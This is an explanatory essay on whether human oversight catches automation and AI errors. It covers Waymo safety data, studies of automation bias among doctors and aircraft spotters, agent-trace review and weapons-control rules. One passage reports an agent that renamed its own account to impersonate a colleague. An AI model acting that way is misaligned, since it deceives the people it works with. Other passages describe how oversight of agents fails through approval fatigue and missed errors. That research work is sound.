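By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares them with average human drivers in the same areas, adjusting for where in each city the cars travel:

| Crashes | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% |
| Any airbag deployment | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 95% |

Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. Waymo raised the human rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower. The data don't yet cover enough miles for a separate result on deaths.

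An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024, also favours the driverless cars. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across four areas, but more in one of them, Austin.

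This is strong evidence that the cars are safer than ordinary drivers on the city streets where they operate. It doesn't show whether a supervisor would make them safer still, because the comparison doesn't include people monitoring the cars. A supervisor could now prevent at most 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, and might add some. If supervisors took over for 5% of the miles and drove them as safely as the average person, they would have to prevent about 24% of the injury crashes on the remaining miles to keep the overall injury crash rate from rising. Trained safety drivers are probably better than average, which would lower that figure.

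About half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions. If most of these still involve another vehicle hitting a Waymo from behind, as in 2019, a supervisor could do little to prevent them.

### Closed freeways and remote staff

Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways because its cars have driven too few miles there for a comparison. The cars have also repeatedly made errors on freeways that a person at the wheel would have had a good chance of catching. In 2026 the company recalled thousands of robotaxis after some drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

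On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). One car had tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them, its second freeway halt of the year.

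A safety driver would not have needed fast reactions to notice a closed ramp. Such errors also recur because every car runs much the same software, whereas a human driver who misreads a sign seldom affects how others read it.

Waymo's cars can contact remote workers for information about an unusual scene. By Waymo's account, the car starts the exchange, so the worker has little chance to catch an error that the software hasn't recognised as a problem. The company says an outside audit found that its remote assistance follows industry best practice, but its safety comparison doesn't include how often cars request help or how often the answers are wrong. The 82% figure therefore describes the cars and their remote staff together.

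Less is known about robotaxis that still carry a safety monitor. No other company seems to have published replays of its monitors' interventions in 2025 or 2026, so outsiders can't tell how many crashes those monitors prevented. Waymo's detailed figures are for its 2019 software.

### Where driverless cars are a poor guide

Waymo removed its safety drivers after they had helped improve the software. Engineers replayed the drivers' takeovers, corrected the faults they found, and kept the scenes as tests for later versions. The driverless results therefore do not support skipping supervision while a system is new.

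Few other high-consequence systems can build a comparable record. The Patriot record from Iraq covers only 11 engagements. Even if the next 11 had no errors, the true error rate could still be above 20%.

Past performance is also a better guide when nobody is trying to cause a failure. In one of Waymo's replays, a driver cut in and braked hard for no visible reason, apparently out of hostility, and the simulated cars touched at 1 mph. A military enemy who discovered that a system mislabelled a certain flight path could exploit the error repeatedly, and the error rate measured before the discovery would then be far too low.

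A robotaxi on a city street can usually stop when its software can't interpret a scene, which gives a remote worker time to respond. Stopping in a freeway lane is much more dangerous, and an airliner can't stop in flight. Without pilots, its automation would have to handle a failed sensor until landing.

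## Experiments with people checking AI output

A safety driver has as good a view of the road as the car's sensors, but someone checking an AI model's diagnosis usually has to judge a finished answer, and may have less knowledge relevant to the question than the model.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, the two together performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

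The result depended on who was better at the task. When people outperformed the AI, the pair beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI outperformed people, the pair did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. One of the studies used the same design for several tasks, including these two:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% right | 55% right | 69% right |
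| Classifying birds | 73% right | 81% right | 90% right |

The AI made 27 errors per hundred cases in both tasks. On the bird task, people working with the AI made ten, so they must have corrected at least 17 of its errors. On the hotel-review task, they made 31, so they added four more errors than they removed. If they caught nine of the AI's 27 errors, for example, they also changed 13 right answers to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI, which seems plausible but is a guess about the cause.

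Later medical studies mostly fit this pattern. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors who could use GPT-4 with those who had only conventional resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the study included 50 doctors, and the median score was 76% for those with the model and 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 trial in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors with AI still weren't clearly better than AI alone. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, described by Medical Economics, also found no advantage for doctors with AI over AI alone.

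### Doctors given wrong advice

Average scores don't show what happens when the AI is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They saw suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
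|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread most of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. The gaps probably overstate how much wrong suggestions lowered accuracy compared with having no AI, because correct suggestions may have raised the scores in the first column.

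Training may not solve the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically diagnosed six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, but for half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the difference after adjustment was 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points.

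About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped, and untrained doctors might have done even worse.

A doctor who agrees with a wrong AI suggestion might have made the same mistake without it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) tested for this by comparing pathologists' diagnoses of the same cases with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologists agreed with its error in 93. In 81 of those 93, their unassisted diagnosis was also wrong, so the AI apparently changed a right diagnosis to a wrong one in the other 12. It also helped correct 477 wrong diagnoses.

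### When the AI is better than its checker

The pathologists caught 26 of the AI's 120 errors, or 22%. But their final diagnosis was wrong in about 9% of all readings, which implies that they rejected a correct AI diagnosis 366 times, or about 14 times for every error they caught. At those rates, the AI would have to be wrong nearly one time in four for the pathologists to reduce the total number of errors, but it was wrong about one time in 44.

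*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer, had a similar result. Examiners disregarded correct AI advice and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases, and reached a correct diagnosis despite wrong advice in about 5%.

If all errors were equally harmful, both groups of patients would have been better off with the AI's diagnosis alone. But having a person check the lung diagnoses would be worthwhile if a missed AI error did more than about 14 times as much harm as a wrong override. These studies don't report the harm from each error, so we can't tell from them whether checking was worthwhile.

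Averages can also hide rare disasters. If the AI made a catastrophic error once in 10,000 readings, there would be about a 59% chance of seeing none in 5,264 readings. Catching one such error could justify many needless corrections, as long as those corrections did little damage. It is unclear, though, whether a checker would catch it, since people are worse at noticing rare targets. An absurd dose may be easier to recognise than a subtle misdiagnosis, but a doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse all let the 39-fold overdose at UCSF through.

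Giving the checker a narrower job, such as looking only for severe errors, might help by leaving fewer chances to change a correct answer to a wrong one, but there is little direct evidence for this. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. The average result was favourable, but it could have been due to chance.

Some checkers also have little knowledge of their own to contribute. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), doctors working without AI chose the best treatment in only 47% of complex cases. This makes Bainbridge's objection more serious, because when such doctors disagree with the AI, they often can't tell whether the mistake is theirs or the AI's.

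### Identifying aircraft with AI advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested whether knowing more about AI makes people rely on it less. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to look at each of ten partly hidden aircraft.

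In most rounds, participants then received advice from what the researchers described as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested, and chose at random whether the advice was right.

People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. This rose to 25% among people with more background, then fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to people becoming overconfident about AI when they know a little about it and learning its limits as they learn more.

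The evidence for over-reliance is weaker than the curve suggests. Changing an answer is sensible if the advice is likely to be better than one's own judgement, and participants got only 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance. The top of the knowledge scale is also based on few people, since only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the other group. The cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser had been tested extensively and 4.6% when it had not, while testing made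 little difference to the comparison group.

Military education may explain the difference, but the cadets also took part three years later and got 77% of practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the other participants. The estimates adjust for practice scores, but not for everything else that distinguishes people who get into West Point.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, but this figure probably overstates how often they wrongly overrode the AI. The number of rounds analyzed is about the number in which participants received any AI advice, so many of the "rejections" were probably people keeping a correct answer that the AI had agreed with.

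### Whether explanations and warnings help

In Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis, neither confidence scores nor explanations, which might let people follow the AI's reasoning and catch its errors, made a significant difference to how well people and AI did together. *AI Consilium* also cites an experiment in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

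Explanations can even make people less accurate. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested 111 medical students in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. Misleading explanations lowered the students' accuracy, while correct ones were not significantly better than none. The students may have lacked the knowledge to tell a good explanation from a plausible bad one. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of an AI tool for skin conditions, with nearly 800 participants ranging from laypeople to primary care doctors. The tool's explanations were much less persuasive to people with clinical training, but still had some effect on them.

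A system could instead withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians. Their treatment decisions were 62% accurate without AI, 50% accurate when they saw inaccurate predictions, and 55% accurate when the system withheld those predictions. But withholding them also led clinicians to miss more patients who needed treatment, perhaps because they took the missing prediction as reassurance. The students in Skitka's flight simulator similarly missed events that their aid failed to announce.

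A blunt warning looks more promising. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified images of dark and light cells with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. When its advice was wrong, participants made errors 29% of the time if they had been told nothing about its accuracy, 20% if they had been told it was 80% correct, and 13% if they had been told it was 20% wrong, although the last two statements mean the same thing. The warning did not seem to make people less accurate when the AI was right. But counting cells is simple, and people may stop noticing a warning they see every day.

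### Finding errors in an agent's work

An AI *agent* carries out a task in many steps, such as searching websites, running programs and editing files. The record of those steps is called a *trace*. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of whether people can use traces to find errors. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

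In the first study, participants supervised an agent that used a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had estimated a youth ticket price that it couldn't find. Only three participants noticed, and none of the three reached the right answer.

The second study compared ways to summarise a trace. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The tasks differed between designs, so easier tasks may explain some of the gap.

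Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built the list into a new display, with links to the evidence in the trace, and compared it with the ordinary display. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements overall | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

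The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy rose slightly with the new display because participants rejected two fewer right answers. The new display also saved time, but it made people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement or decline in the catch rate.

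These participants judged one finished task at a time and knew they were looking for errors. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that ordinary use makes oversight harder. An agent produces plans, messages and actions faster than a person can read them. It also asks for permission so often that users eventually stop paying attention to what they are approving, a problem known as *approval fatigue*. People who delegate the work also lose the skills they need to judge it. If developers train new models on users' feedback, careless approvals may reinforce the behaviour that the users should have stopped.

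Mitchell and colleagues' argument is Bainbridge's, applied to agents. They propose deliberate pauses at important decisions, displays that help users regain their understanding of the task, rotation between jobs, and practice at doing the work without AI. Their case seems strong on attention, where it fits decades of experiments. There is less evidence that working with agents causes fatigue, and some of it is users' own descriptions of their work. The paper draws on existing research and does not measure how the share of errors people catch changes over months of supervising agents.

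A high approval rate would not prove that users are careless in approving an AI agent's requests. Suppose two requests in a hundred are dangerous. A user who approves 98 of them may have stopped both dangerous requests, or may have approved both and refused two harmless ones. To tell the difference, a company could plant dangerous requests in a safe test environment, much as airports add images of weapons to baggage X-rays.

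### Approving steps or reviewing results

Approving each step lets a person stop an action before it happens, though they may not see how it fits into the whole task. If they review the result instead, they can compare it with the original request, but it may be too late to reverse a payment or recover a deleted file.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was stored. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited 81 turns for a reply. Someone reviewing the result would have noticed the missing code, but perhaps not the renamed account. Someone asked to approve the renaming would have had a good chance of stopping it.

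Wang and colleagues used an AI model to analyse 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. The error typically entered about 18% of the way through the run and became visible much later. In 72% of the runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed, which a careful human reader might have noticed. The agents usually didn't act on it. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often similar warning signs appear in successful runs, and a reviewer who reacted to every such sign might stop many good runs.

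The break-even condition is also much stricter for step-by-step approval. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps per task and makes one harmful mistake in every 20 tasks:

| | Reviewing results | Approving each step |
|---|---|---|
| Share of items with a harmful mistake | 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Share of harmful mistakes caught | 50% | 50% |
| Highest rate of wrong rejections at which the check still reduces errors | 2.6% | 0.05% |

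If all errors are equally serious, the person approving steps has to be about 50 times less likely to reject a correct step than a wrong one. But refusing a harmless step may waste only a minute, while approving a wrong one may be irreversible. This favours asking for approval before a few actions that can't be undone and reviewing the rest afterwards. The agent in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study worked roughly this way, since it needed permission for irreversible actions.

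Reviewing every result can also be too much work. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave experts in computer science and psychology 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check each one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases or on the kinds of mistake they expected the AI to make. That is probably a better use of their time, but they are likely to miss kinds of error they don't expect.

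## Rules that require human control and the arguments over them

Governments have adopted several rules on human control of AI and automated weapons, and the rules differ in what the person must be able to do. If a rule only requires a person to check each AI answer, someone with 15 seconds per answer can comply with it but may catch few errors.

### What the rules ask

Pentagon Directive 3000.09 sets American policy on autonomous weapons. Its 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials can approve a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself if they review it before development and again before fielding, so the directive does not require a human in the loop. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the aircraft-identification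 experiment and was then a Pentagon official, told reporters that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon (Breaking Defense (2023)).

The phrase about human judgment dates from 2012. The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) called it a centrepiece of the American position at the United Nations, while Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving it ambiguous. Some flexibility makes sense, because a ship under missile attack has less time for judgment than an analyst planning a strike. But without a definition, it is hard to show that any weapon breaks the rule.

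The directive also requires realistic tests of the weapon and an interface that trained operators readily understand. Before fielding, senior reviewers are meant to consider whether the interface and training allow people to exercise judgment. Operator-supervised systems that defend a base or ship against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from this review. The exemption seems to cover Patriot and Aegis in automatic mode, although exempt systems still need ordinary testing.

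On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The 2023 wording may already be out of date. Senator Ruben Gallego questioned the "compressed" timetable in a letter described in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

Congress may turn parts of the directive into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that a Senate committee finished in June. The bill would require weapons to give operators adequate monitoring data, let them intervene or end an attack, and keep records of how the software selected targets. Congress had not finalized the bill by late October, when the Center for American Progress urged it to include strong protections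 in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026).

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This political commitment does not define control or include a way to verify compliance. The Senate draft would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban.

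Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or in some medical devices, so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act excludes military uses. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, reject an output and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. The article was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to as late as December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

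Awareness alone may not achieve much, because explaining typical automation errors to students in Linda Skitka's flight simulator did not help them notice events the aid failed to announce.

None of these rules sets a minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch. Article 14's requirement that oversight be effective comes closest to requiring evidence, but a provider could try to meet it by pointing to training materials and a stop button.

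### Someone may refuse

The popular case for human control of nuclear weapons appeals to Stanislav Petrov, who rejected a false missile warning in 1983. Keating writes that people who call for a human in the loop presumably have someone like him in mind. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Warning systems will sometimes fail in ways that their designers did not foresee.
2. A person may recognise the failure and refuse to act.
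3. A machine with the authority to launch would act on the false warning.
4. A mistaken launch would be catastrophic and irreversible.
5. Therefore a person must hold the final decision.

Petrov's case shows that a person can refuse, but not how often people would. The argument for human control still holds for nuclear warnings even if people are unreliable, because serious warnings have almost always been false. Suppose 99 out of 100 are false. Officers who catch only half of the false ones prevent about 50 mistaken launches and can dismiss at most one real attack. Even that mistake need not leave the country defenceless if its forces can survive an attack and retaliate.

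The claim about the machine is less certain. Engineers could program a machine to wait for radar confirmation or a nuclear explosion, and it would also have held back in 1983. This weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it, because the machine could still fail in some other unforeseen way.

The argument is harder to apply to systems that are usually right. A person free to reject such a system's output will see far more correct outputs than wrong ones, and may act against a correct one, as the *Vincennes* crew did.

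Keating objects that human control of the final decision doesn't extend to the information behind it. People made every decision about the Chinese ship in 2026, yet they nearly boarded it because of a false report written with AI. People also caught the error, so the episode gives some support to both sides. But nobody outside the military knows exactly how they found it. A rule about who gives the final order would not by itself require anyone to check where a report came from. Jacquelyn Schneider told Keating that AI makes it harder to see where a claim came from. If so, the person making the final decision may have no grounds for refusing.

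In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) defends human judgment despite a terrible mistake of his own. He led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, and his snipers and machine-gun team both reported movement. He authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location and wounded two Rangers.

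Ramos thinks AI that combined sensor data and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. But he argues that machines should not make lethal decisions in close ground combat, because they calculate probabilities and can't judge a person's intent. A child crouching by a road, for example, might be playing, hiding or planting a bomb. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace.

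Ramos's examples show why the task is hard, but he gives no error rates for soldiers or machines, so the examples don't establish that soldiers do it better. Soldiers may also use probabilities without putting numbers on them. His exception for the sky, where he expects sensors to tell targets apart easily, is too broad. A Patriot battery's computer labelled a British Tornado jet as a missile in fairly open airspace.

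### Approval as a formality

Critics of human-control rules argue that they can make matters worse:

1. Many overseers lack the time, information or skill to catch the system's errors.
2. Institutions require human approval without checking whether it catches any.
3. The approval makes the system look safer and gives the institution someone to blame.
4. Therefore such rules can protect a faulty system instead of the people it affects.

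Ben Green surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and found that people mostly can't perform the oversight the policies require. He argues that the policies therefore legitimise flawed algorithms and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. The psychologist John Hawley similarly thought that a Patriot missile system with a poorly trained crew was fully automated in practice.

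The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls the person who takes the blame a *moral crumple zone*. In her analogy, the operator protects the technology and its makers by absorbing the blame, just as the front of a car protects the people inside by crumpling. Her examples include Three Mile Island and Air France 447.

Strong evidence shows that requiring people to supervise automation doesn't ensure that they do. Tesla tells drivers to stay attentive while using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. Kahn and colleagues report that American regulators found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a role. The regulators concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that added checks and alerts, but four months later the regulators opened an investigation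 into the update.

The evidence on whether operators take the blame is more mixed. Kahn and colleagues describe how a faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. After Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. But she could have prevented the crash by watching the road, so she had more control than Elish's term suggests. The Pentagon disciplined nobody after the *Vincennes* shootdown, and Ethiopia's report on its 737 MAX crash blamed Boeing alone. Who takes the blame may depend on who investigates.

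This argument counts only against ineffective checks. Gaube and colleagues also worry that oversight can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm, and they propose assigning oversight at several levels. One person might correct individual outputs while others look for patterns over weeks and redesign the system. The outdated entry for the school in Minab needed the second kind of oversight, since several reviews of the building had not corrected it.

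Green would require an agency to show, with evidence, that its use of an algorithm is justified and that its form of oversight works. The public would then have a say before the agency went ahead. This seems a better rule than simply requiring approval, though it would be hard to apply to secret weapons.

### Removing the person

Another group thinks human control is often a mistake:

1. In some tasks, machines make fewer errors than people.
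2. When a machine rarely errs, a person checking it may add more errors than they remove.
3. The aim should be to minimise harm.
4. Therefore the person should be removed from those tasks.

Uber made a similar argument for air taxis in 2016. Some of the best support comes from Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, who combined 106 experiments and found that when AI alone outperformed people alone, the two together did worse, on average, than AI alone. Waymo's record also shows that driverless cars can be much safer than ordinary drivers.

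But a machine that outperforms a person can still benefit from that person's check. Even a mediocre checker may be valuable if they can detect something the machine can't and if mistaken interventions do little harm, as they did when Waymo's safety drivers made them.

The machine's error rate also has to hold where people will use it. ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group) warned in April 2026 that a model trained on overhead images of Houston would not perform well on images of Russia or Germany, where the landscape differs. An enemy can also feed the model misleading data. No military has a combat record for such systems comparable to Waymo's record on city streets.

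The case for removing human control from weapons often rests on speed rather than accuracy. ARI thinks this case is strongest where an enemy jams communications, because a drone that needs human approval would then be useless. But ARI also points out that nobody could then recall a drone that picked the wrong target. This matters less for a drone that attacks ships in an empty stretch of sea than for one over a town, because it has fewer chances to hit a civilian.

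### Accountability and law

Some reasons for human control don't depend on error rates. The law of war requires commanders to distinguish civilians from fighters and to weigh the expected civilian harm of an attack against its military advantage. Directive 3000.09 places the duty of care on the people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon. A court can punish a negligent commander but not a machine. Ramos immediately told his commander that he took responsibility for the order to fire, and many people think someone should always be able to take responsibility for a killing.

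Accountability is a serious reason to keep a responsible person, but it doesn't settle where in the process that person should be. A commander could answer for the decision to deploy an autonomous weapon without approving each shot. And, as Elish argues, it is unfair to punish operators for approving an error they had no real chance to notice. Accountability therefore requires some of the same things as a good safety check, including enough time and information to decide differently.

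Accountability and reducing mistaken deaths can still conflict as aims. Suppose that removing human approval halved the number of civilians killed by mistake. Someone who values accountability for its own sake might keep the approval anyway, but they would be accepting the extra deaths and should say how many would be too many. If the machine made more mistakes than the person, both aims would favour keeping the approval.

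### Remedies

Several changes might make human control more effective, but they vary in how much evidence supports them and how much they slow a decision.

One option is to require two types of sensor to agree before anyone acts. Suppose each sensor gives a false alarm in one check out of 1,000 and misses one real attack in 100. If their errors are independent, requiring both to agree reduces false alarms to one in a million, but it nearly doubles the share of attacks missed, to about one in 50. American officers used this kind of comparison to dismiss the false warnings of 1979 and 1980. Two sensors of the same type are less useful, because a single problem, such as ice, can affect both. The rule also has to require each sensor to detect a positive sign of a threat. The crew that shot down the Tornado had two apparent signs of a threat, but one was only a missing reply to an identification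 query.

Adding a second person has a poor record when both people look at the same information. In Skitka's experiment, working in pairs did not help. The officers who conferred in 1979 had direct sensor data as well as the faulty warning, and this probably mattered more than their number. The AI Act requires at least two people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. There are exceptions for some police and border uses. Two people who check the same blurry photograph may still make the same mistake.

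A crew can also hold fire unless it has a good reason to shoot. Directive 3000.09 applies this in a limited way by requiring a weapon that can't complete an attack within its set limits to stop or prompt the operator. Commanders in Iraq tried holding fire with Patriot after the Tornado was lost. Keeping launchers on standby did not prevent the loss of an American jet. A stricter rule then required batteries to get the Air Force's permission to fire, but it was never tested against ballistic missiles because no more arrived.

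Airports already plant images of weapons in baggage X-rays. A similar programme could measure how often analysts accept false targets, and it might keep them alert, though it would probably also cause more false alarms. But planting false threats in a live weapon system would be reckless. The American missile alarm of November 1979 began when test data reached a live display, so the military would need a separate simulator or some reliable way to keep a test from leading to an attack.

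ARI proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for urgent defence. Five seconds is probably far too short. Israeli officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target that Lavender suggested, and still acted as a rubber stamp. The operators who fired on the Tornado had about a minute. A longer minimum could stop managers from setting a pace too fast for anyone to check anything, but it would help only if reviewers had other evidence to look at.

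The most promising remedy is to test the operators and the system together before deployment, with realistic faults and time pressure. Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS fell short because they left out the other alerts. A basic test could use as few as 29 faults. If the faults were independent and representative and crews caught them all, testers could be about 95% confident that crews would miss fewer than one in ten such faults. The test would also have to include many correct outputs, to measure how often crews rejected them. Joint tests can identify bad arrangements much more easily than they can certify excellent ones, which would take thousands of faults.

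| Remedy | Use in practice | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Two types of sensor | American missile warning | Minutes, because radar sees a missile later than satellites do |
| Second person with separate information | American missile-warning posts | Under six minutes in November 1979 |
| Holding fire by default | Patriot in Iraq, after the Tornado was lost | Time to get permission, which a ballistic missile may not allow |
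| Planted failures | Airport baggage screening | About 3% more images, at one in 34 bags |
| Minimum review time | Proposed by ARI | For 1,000 targets reviewed one at a time, 83 minutes at five seconds each |
| Joint testing | Partly, in aircraft certification | None during operations, but later fielding |

The Senate draft would make the Pentagon's testing office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses. If the repository included errors that operators caught, it would begin to supply the data that accident files leave out. But operators would have to report these errors, and many don't think they're worth reporting.
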